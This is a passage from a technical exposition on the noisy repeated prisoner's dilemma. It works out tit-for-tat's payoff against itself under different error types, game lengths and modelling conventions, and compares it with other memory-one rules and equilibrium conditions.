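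The payoff stays between P and R only if T + S is at least 2P, which the usual conditions on the payoffs do not guarantee. With S = −4 instead of 0, alternation gives a lower average payoff than mutual defection, and the formula becomes 1 − s + 3s². The payoff falls below P, to about 0.92, when s is 1/6, because mistaken cooperation is then common enough to start alternation but does not often lead to mutual cooperation.

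*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) uses one-sided errors in a model of *indirect* reciprocity, in which players respond to each other's reputations. A player who intends to help may fail, for example because of a lack of resources, while a player who intends to defect always succeeds. This is a natural assumption wherever cooperation takes effort and defection means doing nothing.

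For tit-for-tat, the assumption means b = 0, so mutual defection is the only pattern the players never leave. With a = 0.01, a pair that starts in mutual cooperation stays there for about 50 rounds, alternates for about 100, and then defects forever. Its long-run average is 1, less than half of what the equal-error calculation gives. In the opposite case, a = 0, every pair eventually cooperates forever, including pairs that opened with mutual defection. The opening doesn't affect the long-run average in either case, because each has only one pattern that the players never leave.

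Knowing that errors are rare is therefore not enough to determine tit-for-tat's payoff against itself. The familiar figure of 2.25 also requires that players be as likely to defect when they mean to cooperate as to cooperate when they mean to defect. This is a conventional assumption about the players' circumstances and doesn't follow from the tit-for-tat rule.

### Misreading a move

Perception errors affect tit-for-tat exactly as implementation errors do, whichever way the player misreads the move. El Seidy and colleagues compare the two kinds of error using the strategy's four cooperation probabilities. If a player misreads the co-player's last move with probability ε, these probabilities become (1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε), the same as with implementation errors at that rate.

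All the results above therefore carry over. If misreadings are equally likely in both directions, the long-run average is 2.25. Otherwise, the probability of taking C for D replaces a, and the probability of taking D for C replaces b. A player may also make both kinds of error. A misreading and a wrong move in the same round cancel out, so a player with a 1% chance of each departs from the rule in 1.98% of rounds. The higher rate makes each pattern end sooner but leaves the average at 2.25.

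The equivalence holds because tit-for-tat always responds differently to C and to D, and ignores its own last move. Other rules lack one or both of these properties:

- AllD pays no attention to what the other player did, so misreading has no effect on it. Two AllD players who only misread earn exactly 1, compared with about 1.03 if they make the wrong move 1% of the time.
- Grim, the rule (1, 0, 0, 0), becomes (1 − ε, ε, 0, 0) when it misreads the co-player. It responds to the co-player's move only if it has just cooperated itself, so two grim players who reach DD never leave it. With implementation errors they occasionally do.
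- Win-stay, lose-shift needs both players' moves. El Seidy and colleagues let a player misremember its own last move too, with probability λε. Win-stay, lose-shift then errs at a rate of about (1 + λ)ε, while tit-for-tat still errs at a rate of ε.

The kind of error can matter more for rules with a longer memory. *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors* (Ioannou, 2014) simulated the evolution of *finite automata*, rules that choose each move according to an internal state and update that state as the game goes on. Perception errors harmed these rules more than implementation errors did. A misreading can affect an automaton's internal state for many rounds, whereas tit-for-tat responds only to the other player's latest move. The equivalence of the two kinds of error for tit-for-tat therefore does not extend to noisy games in general.

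### Taking turns

In many real exchanges, the players do not move at the same time. A vampire bat that shares blood with a hungry companion gets help in return, if at all, on some later night. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, compare the usual simultaneous game with one in which the players strictly take turns, each seeing the other's latest move before making its own. They find that two error-free tit-for-tat players have three closed classes when they move simultaneously, but taking turns eliminates the alternating pattern and leaves only two.

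When the players move in turn, the second player copies the first player's opening move, the first copies that copy, and so on. Every move therefore belongs to a single chain, which without errors is all C or all D. The players cannot alternate in exploiting each other, because that requires two chains, one of C and one of D.

Tit-for-tat is no better at recovering from mistakes in the alternating game, even though play has fewer patterns. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) point out in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* that one accidental defection makes both players defect until someone makes another mistake. If players are equally likely to defect by mistake and to cooperate by mistake, they cooperate in half of their moves, as they do in the simultaneous game.

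The payoff is the same too, at least in the donation game, which Park and colleagues use for both versions. When moves are not simultaneous, any grouping of them into rounds is arbitrary, so it makes sense to attach a cost and a benefit to each act of cooperation. The game is then additive, and cooperating half the time earns half the payoff from mutual cooperation, whether the defections come in long runs or in alternation. If the two kinds of mistake have different rates, the share of cooperation is again b/(a + b).

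Zagorsky and colleagues calculated payoffs for 100-round matches in which cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 3, with an error rate of 5%. Two tit-for-tat players score 104.5 each, compared with 200 if they never erred. The single-chain calculation gives the same number. An average of 1 point per round, half the payoff for mutual cooperation, accounts for 100 points. The other 4.5 come from the opening, because the players start out cooperating and mistakes take time to erase this advantage. Two AllC players score 190 each under the same conditions, because each mistake affects only the move in which it occurs.

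Park and colleagues also consider games in which chance decides who moves next, so that the same player may move twice in a row. If a tit-for-tat player defects by accident and then moves again before the other has responded, it copies the other's last move, which was to cooperate, and the pair goes on cooperating. When each player is equally likely to move next, this undoes half of all accidental defections. It also undoes half of all accidental cooperation during mutual defection, so with equal error rates the players still cooperate only half the time.

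## Long games and rare errors: why the order of the limits matters

In an endless game, two tit-for-tat players with equal error rates average 2.25 a round, however rare the errors are. But a pair that expects to play ten rounds and errs once in a million moves will almost certainly cooperate throughout and earn 3 a round. A single formula covers both cases.

### The payoff when the game can end

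Suppose both players open with C, each errs with probability ε in every later round, and the continuation probability δ is below 1. Both chains of copied moves then start at C. In each chain, the probability of C minus the probability of D starts at 1, and each later round multiplies this difference by 1 − 2ε. After n later rounds the difference is m = (1 − 2ε)ⁿ, so the probability of C is (1 + m)/2.

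The chains are independent, which gives the probability of each outcome in that round:

- CC: (1 + m)²/4
- CD and DC: (1 − m²)/4 each
- DD: (1 − m)²/4

Multiplying these by R, S, T and P and collecting terms gives an expected payoff of

(R + S + T + P)/4 + ((R − P)/2)m + ((R + P − S − T)/4)m².

The discounted payoff weights the round by (1 − δ)δⁿ. Both m and m² shrink by a constant factor each round, so the weighted terms form geometric series, and the payoff per round for the whole game is

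Suppose two tit-for-tat players both cooperate in the first round, and each later move is independently flipped by mistake with probability ε. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, a player's expected total payoff divided by the expected number of rounds is (R + S + T + P)/4 + ((R − P)/2) · (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − 2ε)) + ((R + P − S − T)/4) · (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − 2ε)²). When ε goes to 0 with δ fixed below 1, this tends to R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. When δ goes to 1 with ε fixed above 0, it tends to (R + S + T + P)/4, the average of the four payoffs, however small ε is. The order of the limits therefore determines whether errors are rare relative to the length of the game.

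The first term is the average payoff in an endless game. The second is what the players gain by cooperating at the start. The third adjusts for how often their moves match, and is zero in the donation game. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula is 2.25 plus the first fraction minus a quarter of the second.

The table applies it to players who err in 1% of moves.

| δ | Expected rounds | Time in CC | Time in alternation | Time in DD | Payoff per round |
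|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 86% | 13% | 1% | 2.91 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 47% | 40% | 13% | 2.53 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 28% | 49% | 23% | 2.29 |

At this error rate, m halves about every 34 rounds. Most ten-round games end before the opening moves lose much of their influence, while a 1,000-round game continues long after that influence is gone.

Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, gets the same result from the transition matrix. The expected total payoff from a given outcome onwards is the payoff for that outcome plus δ times the expected total from the next round onwards. This gives four equations, one for each outcome. The solution for CC is the players' expected total, and multiplying it by 1 − δ gives the formula above. Geritz's errors are misreadings, so none can occur in the first round. Allowing wrong opening moves as well multiplies the two fractions by 1 − 2ε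 and (1 − 2ε)², which lowers the payoff in the first row from 2.91 to 2.90.

Geritz concludes that for small ε the players cooperate with each other most of the time, and approximates the share of time they do so as 1 − 2δε/(1 − δ). (The exact expression printed for this share has a minus sign where a plus belongs, so it gives 0 when ε = 0.) The approximation works for the first row of the table, where it gives 82%, but for the second row it gives −98% with the same 1% error rate. The conclusion therefore requires ε to be small compared with 1 − δ, the chance that the game ends after any given round.

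### Which limit comes first

If the error rate goes to zero while δ stays fixed, both fractions become 1 and the three terms add up to R. This holds for every δ below 1, so the payoff is still R if δ then approaches 1.

If δ approaches 1 first, while ε stays fixed above zero, both fractions go to zero and only the average of the four payoffs remains. Making errors rarer afterwards doesn't change that average. With the usual payoffs, this order gives 2.25, whereas letting ε go to zero first gives 3.

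Brandt and Sigmund (2005) point out in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* that these two limits "do not commute". They studied populations of AllC, AllD and tit-for-tat players in the donation game and found that the order of the limits affects both the players' payoffs and how the populations evolve.

*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* reports a similar discontinuity. In an endless game without errors, repetition helps cooperation to spread among players who use deterministic reactive rules. With any error rate above zero, repetition gives cooperation no advantage. The payoffs cannot jump in this way when δ is below 1. In that case, the paper calculates the shares of the four outcomes as (1 − δ)v₀(I − δM)⁻¹, where v₀ holds the probabilities of the opening outcomes, M is the transition matrix and I is the identity matrix.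 The inverse exists for every δ below 1, so the shares change smoothly as errors appear.

Tit-for-tat doesn't always get the lower value in an endless game, because a theorist can still treat errors as infinitely rare. Economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin did this in 1990, as Bernergård (2010) explains in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, a summary of their paper of the same name. Players in their model first compare long-run average payoffs assuming nobody makes a mistake. If these are equal, the players compare the averages given exactly one mistake, then given two, and so on.

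Two tit-for-tat players who open with C get an average payoff of 3 if neither makes a mistake. After one mistake, they alternate forever and average 2.5. A second mistake leads to CC or DD with equal probability, so the expected average is 2. A third makes them alternate again, so the averages run 3, 2.5, 2, 2.5, 2 and so on. The values from the first mistake onwards average 2.25. But error-free averages take priority in the model, so tit-for-tat counts as earning 3 against itself, and the lower values only break ties.

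Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, instead states results for a small positive probability of mistakes and a small positive discount rate. These conditions don't determine tit-for-tat's payoff. In Maskin's example, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, and two tit-for-tat players can earn anything between 1 and 2 a round, depending on how large the mistake probability is relative to the discount rate. A rule that restores cooperation within a round or two of a mistake earns nearly 2 whenever both are small.

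### Errors per game

The relevant comparison is between the error rate and the chance of the game ending. Let k be their ratio, ε/(1 − δ). Since the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), k is also the expected number of errors per player per game. The fractions in the payoff formula can be rewritten exactly as

1/(1 + 2δk) and 1/(1 + 4δ(1 − ε)k).

If errors become rarer and games become longer in proportion, so that k stays fixed, these approach 1/(1 + 2k) and 1/(1 + 4k), and the payoff approaches a value that depends only on k. The last column gives this value for the donation game, (1 + k)/(1 + 2k), as a share of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

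| Errors per player per game, k | 1/(1 + 2k) | 1/(1 + 4k) | Payoff per round | Share of cooperative payoff in the donation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 2.99 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 2.90 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 2.53 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.29 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 2.25 | 50% |

The payoff is halfway between 3 and 2.25 when k is about 0.6, which is a little over one error per game, counting both players. The limiting formula is already close for games of ten rounds, where it gives 2.91 and the exact payoff is 2.90.

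Rarer errors can therefore reduce the payoff more if games also become longer. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% while lengthening games from 10 rounds to 10,000 raises k from 0.1 to 10 and lowers the payoff from 2.91 to 2.29.

When k is small, two tit-for-tat players lose about k(2R − S − T) per round compared with error-free cooperation, while two AllC players lose about ε(2R − S − T). A tit-for-tat player's error usually affects every remaining round, and with a random ending the expected number of remaining rounds doesn't depend on how long the game has lasted. Each error therefore lowers payoffs by about 1/(1 − δ) times as much as it would between AllC players.

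Zagorsky and colleagues tested their alternating game with error rates of 1%, 5% and 10% and matches of 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds. The results were very similar except where a match was unlikely to contain several errors. In those cases AllC could score more against the grim rule than grim scored against itself. Their two examples are ten rounds with 5% errors and 100 rounds with 1% errors, which give similar expected numbers of errors per player, 0.5 and 1.

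The effect of errors also depends on game length in larger groups. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) describes conditional cooperators whose mistakes eventually end cooperation, so defectors cannot benefit from it indefinitely. In an endless game, any positive error rate is enough. When δ is below 1, mistakes must be frequent enough to end cooperation in time, and the minimum rate falls towards zero as δ approaches 1.

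The value of k also determines how much the mix of errors matters. Suppose players defect by mistake at a rate of 1% but never cooperate by mistake.

| δ | Both kinds of error at 1% | Only mistaken defections, at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.91 | 2.90 |
| 0.99 | 2.53 | 2.17 |
| 0.999 | 2.29 | 1.23 |

In a short game that starts with cooperation, the players rarely intend to defect, so they have few chances to cooperate by mistake. The longer the game, the more the payoff depends on whether such mistakes are possible. Brandt and Sigmund also find that assuming they are possible or impossible matters for direct reciprocity when δ approaches 1.

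### Tournaments, brief encounters and lifelong partnerships

To justify using either 3 or 2.25, a modeller therefore needs to know roughly how many moves the players will make, not just that errors are rare.

In the 200-round matches of Axelrod's first tournament, a 1% error rate would give each player an average of two errors per match. Tit-for-tat's score against its copy would fall from 600 points to roughly 490, or about 2.46 a round. An average of 2.90 would require an error rate of about 0.1%. Rapoport and colleagues argue that tit-for-tat's success depended on the design of the tournaments, and match length is an important part of that design once errors are possible.

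Tit-for-tat earns a slightly higher payoff against itself in games of fixed length than in games of random length with the same mean. With a 1% error rate and a random ending after 200 rounds on average, the payoff is about 2.42. Some of these games last much longer than 200 rounds, and they contribute a large share of all the rounds played, including many long after the first error.

The error-free value of 3 is usually a good approximation for short games. Players who expect five rounds and err 1% of the time earn 2.96. But strangers may misunderstand each other often, and with an error rate of 20%, the same game has k = 1 and pays 2.56.

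Lifelong partnerships tend towards the other extreme, provided the partners interact often. If two people expect their partnership to last 30 years, interact daily and each err once in a thousand moves, they can expect about 11,000 rounds and 11 errors each, and their average payoff is 2.29. The average is 2.46 if they interact weekly and 2.97 if they interact once a year. The partnership's length in years matters only because it affects the number of moves.

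Many theoretical models assume from the start that the game never ends. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) calls infinite repetition without discounting a standard assumption, and in many simulations keeps every probability of cooperating at least 0.0001 away from 0 and 1. In the donation game with infinite repetition, two players as close to tit-for-tat as this allows would earn half the cooperative payoff. If they instead opened with cooperation and expected to play 1,000 rounds, they would earn 92% of it. An expected length of 1,000 rounds is too short to approximate an infinite game here, because each player makes only one error every 10,000 rounds on average.

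When δ reflects impatience as well as the chance of the game ending, later errors carry less weight, so k is no longer the total number of errors in a game. If the partners who interact daily value each round 1% less than the one before, k falls from 11 to about 0.1 and their discounted payoff rises to about 2.9. They make just as many errors over the 30 years, but most of the losses come too late to matter much to them.

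## How evolutionary models assign tit-for-tat a value

A model of an evolving population needs one number for tit-for-tat's payoff against itself, but the four probabilities (1, 0, 1, 0) do not determine one. Modellers get it in six main ways. They can specify the opening move, then either discount later rounds or average over the cycle that follows. They can assume a fixed error rate, let that rate shrink to zero, or allow only rules that are slightly random. They can also simulate a limited number of rounds. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the usual results are 3 and 2.25.

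*The Calculus of Selfishness* (Sigmund, 2010) gives two values for tit-for-tat against itself in the donation game, both correct under their own assumptions. One payoff matrix gives each player b − c per round, assuming that both open by cooperating and make no errors. Another matrix, 18 pages later, gives half that, assuming an endless game with very rare errors.

### Stating the opening move

If the opening move is part of the rule and the continuation probability δ is below 1, every pair of rules has exactly one payoff, with or without errors. Two error-free tit-for-tat players who open with C earn 3 per round for any δ.

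This figure depends entirely on the opening, however long the game is expected to last. Suppose each player opens with C with probability y. It follows from Sigmund's formula for reactive rules that a rule playing against itself in the donation game earns

(b − c) × [(1 − δ)y + δq] / [1 − δ(p − q)].

With p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and δ = 0.99, changing y from 0 to 1 raises the payoff only from 73% to 76% of b − c. For tit-for-tat, q is 0 and p − q is 1, so the factors of 1 − δ cancel and the payoff is y(b − c) for any δ. The same change in y therefore raises it from 0 to b − c. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat's payoff against itself is 1 + 3y − y², also for any δ.

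A modeller therefore needs a reason for setting y to 1, such as Axelrod's definition of tit-for-tat. A model in which new rules arise at random provides no such reason, and will usually contain two versions of tit-for-tat, one that earns 3 against itself and one that earns 1.

In an endless game without errors, the modeller can instead average the payoffs over the cycle the moves settle into. For tit-for-tat against itself, this gives 3, 2.5 or 1, depending on the opening moves.

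Sun, Su and Wang use this method in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, where players on a network play donation games with their neighbours. They apply it only to deterministic rules, because play between random rules may not settle into a cycle. For random rules, a modeller can average the outcome probabilities over time, as Mirani and McAvoy do. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) also averages probabilities over time, but for a game whose payoffs vary periodically from round to round, and it does not model evolution.

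The main objection to both methods is that they assume there are no errors at all. Sun and colleagues show how much this assumption can matter. They consider eight deterministic reactive rules, which combine four possible pairs of responses with two possible openings. Two of these rules are versions of tit-for-tat. Without errors, the version that opens with C always cooperates with itself, and the version that opens with D never does. With rare errors, both versions cooperate with themselves half the time, while the other six rules do so about as often as before.

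That change in the two tit-for-tat rules' payoffs against themselves alone explains why, in this set of rules, repetition stops helping cooperation as soon as errors are possible. Sun and colleagues' indicator of the effect of repetition rises from 5 to infinity, and an infinite value means that repetition has no effect.

A modeller who doesn't want to favour either opening move could have each player choose one by coin toss. Without errors, tit-for-tat then earns 2.25 on average, the same as with equal errors in an endless game, but individual pairs earn 3, 2.5 or 1.

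The replicator dynamics depends only on average payoffs, so it gives the same result in both cases. The difference could matter in a model where players copy one another after comparing scores from only a few games. With coin tosses, some tit-for-tat players would score three times as much as others.

### Assuming a fixed error rate

A modeller can remove the influence of the opening moves by replacing each probability p in a rule with (1 − 2ε)p + ε, where ε is an error rate, and averaging the payoffs over the stationary distribution. Tit-for-tat then earns 2.25 against itself, however small ε is.

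Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, use the Perron–Frobenius theorem to show that the stationary distribution is unique. The theorem applies because errors make every entry of the transition matrix positive. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) relies on a weaker condition, that errors make the matrix *primitive*, meaning that some power of it has only positive entries. After enough rounds, every outcome is then possible from any starting point.

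The method requires the game to last much longer than the average time between errors. It also assumes that mistaken defection and mistaken cooperation are equally likely, unless the modeller gives them separate rates.

The choice of ε also affects comparisons between rules, even though tit-for-tat's own payoff stays at 2.25. When one of two win-stay, lose-shift players makes a mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Each mistake therefore replaces two rounds of mutual cooperation with one round of unequal moves and one of mutual defection, so to a first approximation the players earn 3 − 5ε. With a 1% error rate, they earn 2.95, which is 0.70 more than tit-for-tat earns against itself. At a 50% error rate, the difference disappears because every rule earns 2.25.

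Modellers can guard against this by repeating the analysis with other error rates. Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, gave all 16 deterministic memory-one rules a small error rate and calculated their payoffs from the stationary distributions. They studied the prisoner's dilemma and the other symmetric two-player, two-move games, and found no qualitative differences when they raised the error rate.

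### Letting equal errors vanish

A modeller can avoid choosing an error rate by letting ε approach zero and using the limiting payoff. Nowak, Sigmund and El-Sedy did this in 1995 for every pair of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules, using a direct method to find the limiting shares. El Seidy and colleagues find the shares by a *perturbation method*, which treats the matrix with errors as the error-free matrix with a small change. The method also gives the first correction to the payoff when errors are rare but present.

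Only three different probabilities appear in the matrix for two tit-for-tat players who make errors:

- Both players make their intended moves with probability (1 − ε)² = 1 − 2ε + ε².
- One particular player errs and the other does not with probability ε(1 − ε) = ε − ε².
- Both players err with probability ε².

Grouping the matrix's terms by power of ε gives H + εH₁ + ε²H₂. Each row below is for one outcome in the current round, and its entries are for CC, CD, DC and DD in the next round.

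| Outcome of the last round | H | H₁ | H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −2, 1, 1, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| CD | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −2, 1 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| DC | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, −2, 0, 1 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| DD | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, −2 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

H is the error-free matrix. H₁ describes the effect of single errors, which take probability 2ε from the intended outcome and add ε to each of the two outcomes one mistake away. H₂ corrects for rounds in which both players err.

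The long-run shares also depend on ε, so write them as η + εx + ε²z and so on. Here η is the limit, and x is the correction for small error rates. The entries of η add up to 1, while those of x and z add up to 0. One more round must leave the shares unchanged, and this must hold separately for the terms without ε, the terms in ε and the terms in ε²:

1. ηH = η
2. xH + ηH₁ = x
3. zH + xH₁ + ηH₂ = z

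The first equation is the error-free condition, which allows any η of the form (u, v, v, w). The second picks out one of these. Multiplying η by H₁ gives

(2v − 2u, u − 2v + w, u − 2v + w, 2v − 2w).

H swaps only the middle two entries of x, so xH and x have the same first and last entries. The first and last entries of ηH₁ must therefore be zero, which makes u, v and w equal. Since u + 2v + w = 1, each is 1/4.

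The first entry, 2v − 2u, is the net flow into mutual cooperation per unit of ε, and the last is the net flow into mutual defection. The second equation therefore requires players to enter each pattern as often as they leave it.

The middle entries of the second equation are now zero too, so x₂ = x₃. The third equation gives the rest of x. Each column of H₂ sums to zero, so ηH₂ is zero when the four shares are equal. The first and last entries of xH₁ must then be zero, which makes all four entries of x equal. They sum to 0, so each is 0. The payoff is therefore 2.25, with no correction proportional to ε.

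Balancing the flows can give unequal shares. El Seidy and colleagues pair grim, the rule (1, 0, 0, 0), with (1, 0, 1, 1), a relative of tit-for-tat that also cooperates after mutual defection. Without errors, the pair either cooperates forever or alternates between DC and DD, with grim's move written first. In the limit of rare errors, the shares of CC, CD, DC and DD are 1/5, 0, 2/5 and 2/5, so grim earns 3 and its co-player earns 1. Here the correction lowers grim's payoff to about 3 − ε.

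This convention is weak because H₁ already assumes that intended cooperation and intended defection are equally likely to fail. Sigmund lets intended cooperation fail with probability ε and intended defection with probability kε. As ε approaches zero, tit-for-tat's payoff still depends on k.

### The 16 deterministic rules against themselves

Murase and colleagues list how often each deterministic memory-one rule cooperates when it plays against itself, in the limit of rare, equal errors. The table groups the rules by how often they cooperate and adds each rule's payoff against itself, calculated from the limiting shares.

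| Share of cooperation | Rules | Payoff with 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1), AllC; (1, 0, 0, 1), win-stay, lose-shift; (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 |
| 3/4 | (1, 0, 1, 1); (1, 1, 0, 1) | 2.75 |
| 1/2 | (1, 0, 1, 0), tit-for-tat; (1, 1, 0, 0); (0, 1, 0, 1); (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2.25 |
| 1/2 | (0, 1, 1, 1); (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| 1/4 | (0, 0, 1, 0); (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.75 |
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0), grim; (0, 0, 0, 0), AllD; (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |

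Only three rules reach full cooperation. AllC ignores errors. Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Two players using the third rule, (1, 1, 1, 0), return to CC immediately after a single mistaken defection. They enter mutual defection only if both err in the same round, and a single mistaken move then gets them out, so the time they spend there becomes negligible as errors become rarer.

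Murase and colleagues use the donation game, in which a rule's payoff against itself is b − c times its level of cooperation. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, rules that cooperate equally often can earn different amounts. Six rules cooperate half the time, but two of them earn 2 instead of 2.25. Players using these two rules switch together between mutual cooperation (CC) and mutual defection (DD), so they earn 3 about half the time and 1 the rest, and almost never earn the average of 2.5 that comes from alternating between CD and DC.

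Papers number the rules differently. Win-stay, lose-shift is S₆ in the paper by Murase and colleagues, but S₉ in the work of Sigmund and of El Seidy and colleagues. Tit-for-tat is S₁₀ in both systems.

The table of limits by El Seidy and colleagues also appears to contain a misprint. For (1, 0, 1, 1) against itself, it gives shares in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1 : 1, which would mean cooperation in 3/5 of moves. Balancing the flows gives 2 : 1 : 1 : 0, because two players with this rule leave mutual defection at once. They therefore cooperate in 3/4 of moves, which agrees with the tables by Sigmund and by Murase and colleagues.

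### Allowing only slightly random rules

Some modellers avoid the problem by allowing only probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. This excludes tit-for-tat itself, but it gives every pair of rules a single stationary distribution. Nowak's reasons for this choice are that probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 would imply behaviour without any noise, and that some pairs of deterministic rules have payoffs that depend on the initial moves.

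In Nowak's model, new rules arise by mutation. In many of the simulations, each of a new rule's four probabilities is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.9999 or a random value in between. One mutant in 81 is therefore (0.9999, 0.0001, 0.9999, 0.0001), which is the closest rule to tit-for-tat possible in the model and earns 2.25 against itself.

For these calculations, excluding probabilities of 0 and 1 is equivalent to assuming a fixed error rate ε. The formula (1 − 2ε)p + ε converts a probability p between 0 and 1 into one between ε and 1 − ε, so both methods cover the same rules and give them the same payoffs. But if a player cooperates after one in every 10,000 defections, that cooperation is a mistake under the fixed error rate and part of the player's rule when 0 and 1 are excluded. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues combine the two methods by excluding 0 and 1, because rules such as tit-for-tat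 are unstable against errors, and then studying only rules whose probabilities are all ε or 1 − ε.

Even when exact tit-for-tat is left out, the rules near it have quite different payoffs. The table gives three reactive rules, each within 0.001 of tit-for-tat in both probabilities.

| Cooperates after C (p) | Cooperates after D (q) | Payoff against itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 2.90 |
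| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 2.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 1.26 |

The allowed rule closest to tit-for-tat earns 2.25 only because the lower limit is as far from 0 as the upper limit is from 1. With limits of 0.0001 and 0.9997, it would earn 1.69. Choosing symmetric limits therefore has the same effect on tit-for-tat as assuming equal error rates.

### Simulating a limited number of rounds

Simulation works for any rule that a computer can run, including rules whose memories are too long for the transition matrix to be manageable. If both players remember two rounds, the matrix has 16 rows and 16 columns, and each further round of memory multiplies both numbers by four. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* notes that the matrix method can be extended to rules with long but finite memories, but it also takes payoffs for various strategies from multi-round simulations with the Axelrod Python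 library.

Without errors, two tit-for-tat players who open with C each score 3 per round, however long the match. With errors, the score depends on the number of rounds. At a 1% error rate, the expected score per round is about 2.46 over 200 rounds and approaches 2.25 as matches get longer. The modeller must therefore specify the opening, the error rate and the match length so that readers can interpret the score.

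Scores also vary between simulations, and tit-for-tat needs unusually long matches to average out this variation because each pattern of play lasts many rounds. At a 1% error rate, a player's average score over a match of 100,000 rounds has a standard deviation of about 0.02, roughly 20 times that for two AllC players. At an error rate of 0.01%, the standard deviation rises to about 0.2 because each player makes only about ten errors.

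Running many short matches reduces this variation but does not remove the effect of the opening. The average over a million 200-round matches would still be close to 2.46. More repetitions give a more precise estimate of the payoff in a 200-round game, not of the payoff in an endless one.

### What recent papers use

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use several of these conventions, sometimes in combination. Sun and colleagues discount when the game can end. When it is endless, they find the stationary distribution if players err and otherwise follow the cycle. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* combines matrices that include errors with simulation. Nowak keeps every probability away from 0 and 1.

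The payoffs in the table assume that mistaken defection and mistaken cooperation are equally likely whenever errors occur.

| Convention | Tit-for-tat against itself | What the modeller must choose | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the opening and discount | 3 if both open with C and never err; between 2.25 and 3 if they open with C and err | Opening, δ and any error rate | Sun and colleagues (2025) |
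| State the opening and average over the cycle | 3, 2.5 or 1 | Opening | Sun and colleagues (2025) |
| Fix a positive error rate | 2.25 | Error rate | Sun and colleagues (2025); *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) |
| Let the errors vanish | 2.25 | Ratio of the two kinds of error | Sigmund (2010); Murase and colleagues (2022) |
| Keep probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 | 2.25 for the closest allowed rule | Lowest and highest probabilities | Nowak (2026) |
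| Simulate a limited number of rounds | 3 without errors if both open with C; about 2.46 over 200 rounds with 1% errors | Opening, error rate and number of rounds | *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) |

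## Whether tit-for-tat is still a best reply to itself once errors can happen

Whether players would keep using tit-for-tat depends on how its payoff against itself, which a modeller may set at 3 or 2.25, compares with what other rules would earn against it. A rule is a *best reply* to tit-for-tat if no other rule earns more against tit-for-tat. Two players are in *Nash equilibrium* if each uses a best reply to the other's rule. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two error-free tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation are in equilibrium if the continuation probability δ is at least 2/3.

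In 1984 the game theorists Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out that tit-for-tat against itself is no longer an equilibrium when players can make mistakes. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting. If the other player cooperates anyway, both cooperate in the next round, because the player who made the mistake copies a cooperative move. Forgiving the mistake gives a higher payoff in a long game, so tit-for-tat is not the best reply to a player known to use it.

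### Four histories and two conditions

Retaliating after the mistake earns T, S, T, S and so on, a discounted total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Forgiving earns R in every round, a total of R/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.9, retaliating is worth 26.3 points and forgiving 30. Retaliation is worthwhile only if

T + δS ≥ (1 + δ)R.

In short games, retaliating after a defection earns more than forgiving it. When δ is 0.5, retaliating earns 6.7 and forgiving earns 6. But an unprovoked defection sets off the same alternating defections, so in these games a player also earns more by defecting first. For tit-for-tat to remain a best reply to itself when errors can happen, defecting must earn at least as much as cooperating after the other player defects, but no more than cooperating when neither player has defected.

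A similar conflict arises after the player's own defections. The table compares following tit-for-tat with departing from it for one move and then returning to it. Each outcome lists the player's own move first.

| Last round | Tit-for-tat's move | Payoffs from following the rule | Payoffs from departing once | Condition for following the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | R, R, R, ... | T, S, T, ... | (1 + δ)R ≥ T + δS |
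| CD | D | T, S, T, ... | R, R, R, ... | T + δS ≥ (1 + δ)R |
| DC | C | S, T, S, ... | P, P, P, ... | S + δT ≥ (1 + δ)P |
| DD | D | P, P, P, ... | S, T, S, ... | (1 + δ)P ≥ S + δT |

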